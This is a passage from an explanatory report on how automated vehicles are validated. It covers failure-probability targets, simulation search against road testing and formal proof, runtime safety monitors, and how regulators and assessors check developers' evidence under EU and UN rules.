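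If a search finds a collision at that closing speed with 1.5 seconds to spare, the first claim is false. The developer has to repair the truck or exclude the situation from its operational design domain, then search again. A collision with only 0.8 seconds to spare wouldn't contradict the claim, because the law doesn't require the truck to avoid it. But people could still die in it, so it counts towards the second claim. For valet parking, where speeds are at most 30 km/h, the 2026 amendment removes this distinction and requires the car to avoid colliding with anything in its path or moving into it.

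The second claim allots a tenth of the Commission's indicative target to cut-ins. If the truck meets one cut-in an hour, and one in a hundred of the resulting collisions kills someone, then

$$\text{deaths per hour} = 1 \times P_{\text{fail}} \times 0.01$$

so $P_{\text{fail}}$ has to be below one in a million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3 million random simulations without a collision. Importance sampling could give an estimate with far fewer runs, but the safety case would then have to explain why the search is unlikely to have missed a failure mode. In both cases it also needs evidence for the assumed number of cut-ins and the share of collisions that kill someone. If cut-ins happen ten times an hour, the claim fails even though the simulations were correct.

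For the third claim, the developer might divide closing speed, gap, light and rain into 400 combinations and test 380 of them, which is 95% coverage. This figure is most useful for showing what hasn't been tested. If the other 20 combinations all involve heavy rain at night, the developer can test them or keep the truck off the road in those conditions. The 95% figure can't support the second claim, because it doesn't measure how often the truck fails. The EU regulation allows authorities to assess coverage against minimum thresholds, but it doesn't specify any.

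### Does a developer have to run a search?

In their survey, Corso and colleagues argue that many systems are too complex for formal verification and that testing them in the real world can be too dangerous during development. The Commission's indicative target of fewer than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour strengthens this argument considerably. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night would take more than two years to complete those hours and would expose the public to the risk throughout.

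This shows that developers need evidence beyond road testing, which can come from experts as well as automated search. Experts can think of events that are missing from the disturbance model and that a search would therefore never try, but they don't have time to consider the millions of combinations of known events that a search can test. A developer who relies on only one of these sources will miss failures that the other could find.

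Even a very long search leaves most disturbance trajectories untried, while a formal proof covers all of them, so a proof is better evidence for a small component with a precise specification. But a proof holds only under its assumptions. In Sinha and colleagues' simulations, the hill-climbing car's verified controller sometimes failed when the car did not start from rest. It is also hard to state formally what a perception system must do, as nobody has a complete definition of which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

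Real driving has the advantage of needing neither a simulator nor a disturbance model, and it includes events that nobody thought of. The FIA, the international motoring federation, views the new UN rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

The classic objection is the distance required. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet is at least as safe, it would have to drive

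$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving at an average of 25 mph, day and night, would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. Robotaxi companies in the United States and China had about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to figures in The Korea Herald. On Kalra and Paddock's assumptions, 8,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about two months. But the cars belong to different companies and run different software, and a company may replace its software within that time, as Waymo did after its school bus fault.

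Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give useful results sooner. Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries. This is stronger evidence about overall safety than any published simulation, although it comes from the company itself and covers only the places where its cars drove up to January 2025. The distance is too short to compare deaths, because the average US rate implies only about 0.6 deaths over that many miles. These results also could not have informed the first release, because they come from cars already in service.

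The remaining alternative is to protect people while the system runs. A monitor checks each command from the planner and switches to a simple fallback, such as braking, if the command would break a safety rule. Developers then don't need to predict every way the planner might fail, and the monitor may be small enough to verify formally. But a monitor that uses the same sensors as the planner can miss the same pedestrian the planner misses, and an aircraft can't stop as a fallback. The protection also needs testing. Adaptive stress testing found near collisions that ACAS X, itself a last line of defence against collisions, did not prevent.

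Search therefore needn't be a prerequisite for a system that engineers can verify completely, or for a slow vehicle in a closed area that can always stop in time. The case for requiring it is much stronger for a car or truck in ordinary traffic, because proof can't yet cover the whole system, road data arrive too late for the first release, and a monitor may miss the same hazards as the planner. A developer that hasn't run a search would need to explain convincingly how else it looked for rare combinations of events.

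### Who runs the search, and who checks it

The developer normally runs the search, because it has the software, the simulator and the computers. It also chooses the safety property, the disturbances, the algorithm and when to stop. This creates a conflict of interest, since a weak search finds fewer failures and makes the system look safer.

Under the EU regulation, the authority checks the manufacturer's work mainly through documents, spot checks and physical tests. It can inspect confidential safety analyses at the manufacturer's offices, choose the speeds and positions for track tests, and introduce faults into individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. It may also run physical tests to check the simulator. But it can't replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's competence with its own, and it doesn't have to run its own search.

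An outside assessor could run a black-box validation without seeing inside the system, as the ACAS X researchers did with compiled software. For a car, the assessor would also need a simulator that can supply camera images or laser scans in the right format. Using the developer's simulator is easiest, but its errors would then affect the assessment. Without access to the system's internals, an assessor can show that the system fails, but usually can't explain why or tell whether a repair fixes the cause.

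An assessor who receives a vehicle but no software can only run physical tests. These are slow, so the assessor has to be selective, combining tests close to the reported failures with a random sample of the scenarios the vehicle passed in simulation. The assessor can also ask the developer to run its search on an older version of the software with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, finding no faults in the new version is little evidence that it has none.

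Assessors need considerable expertise for this work. The EU regulation requires them to be competent in ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and in an earlier version of ISO 21448. It doesn't mention statistics or search algorithms. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors' qualifications, levels of simulator credibility and safety margins were unresolved in separate UN discussions about replacing physical tests with virtual ones.

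One authority's mistake could also affect many countries. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. Switzerland asked whether a draft paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive such vehicles. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to approve the safety case before release.
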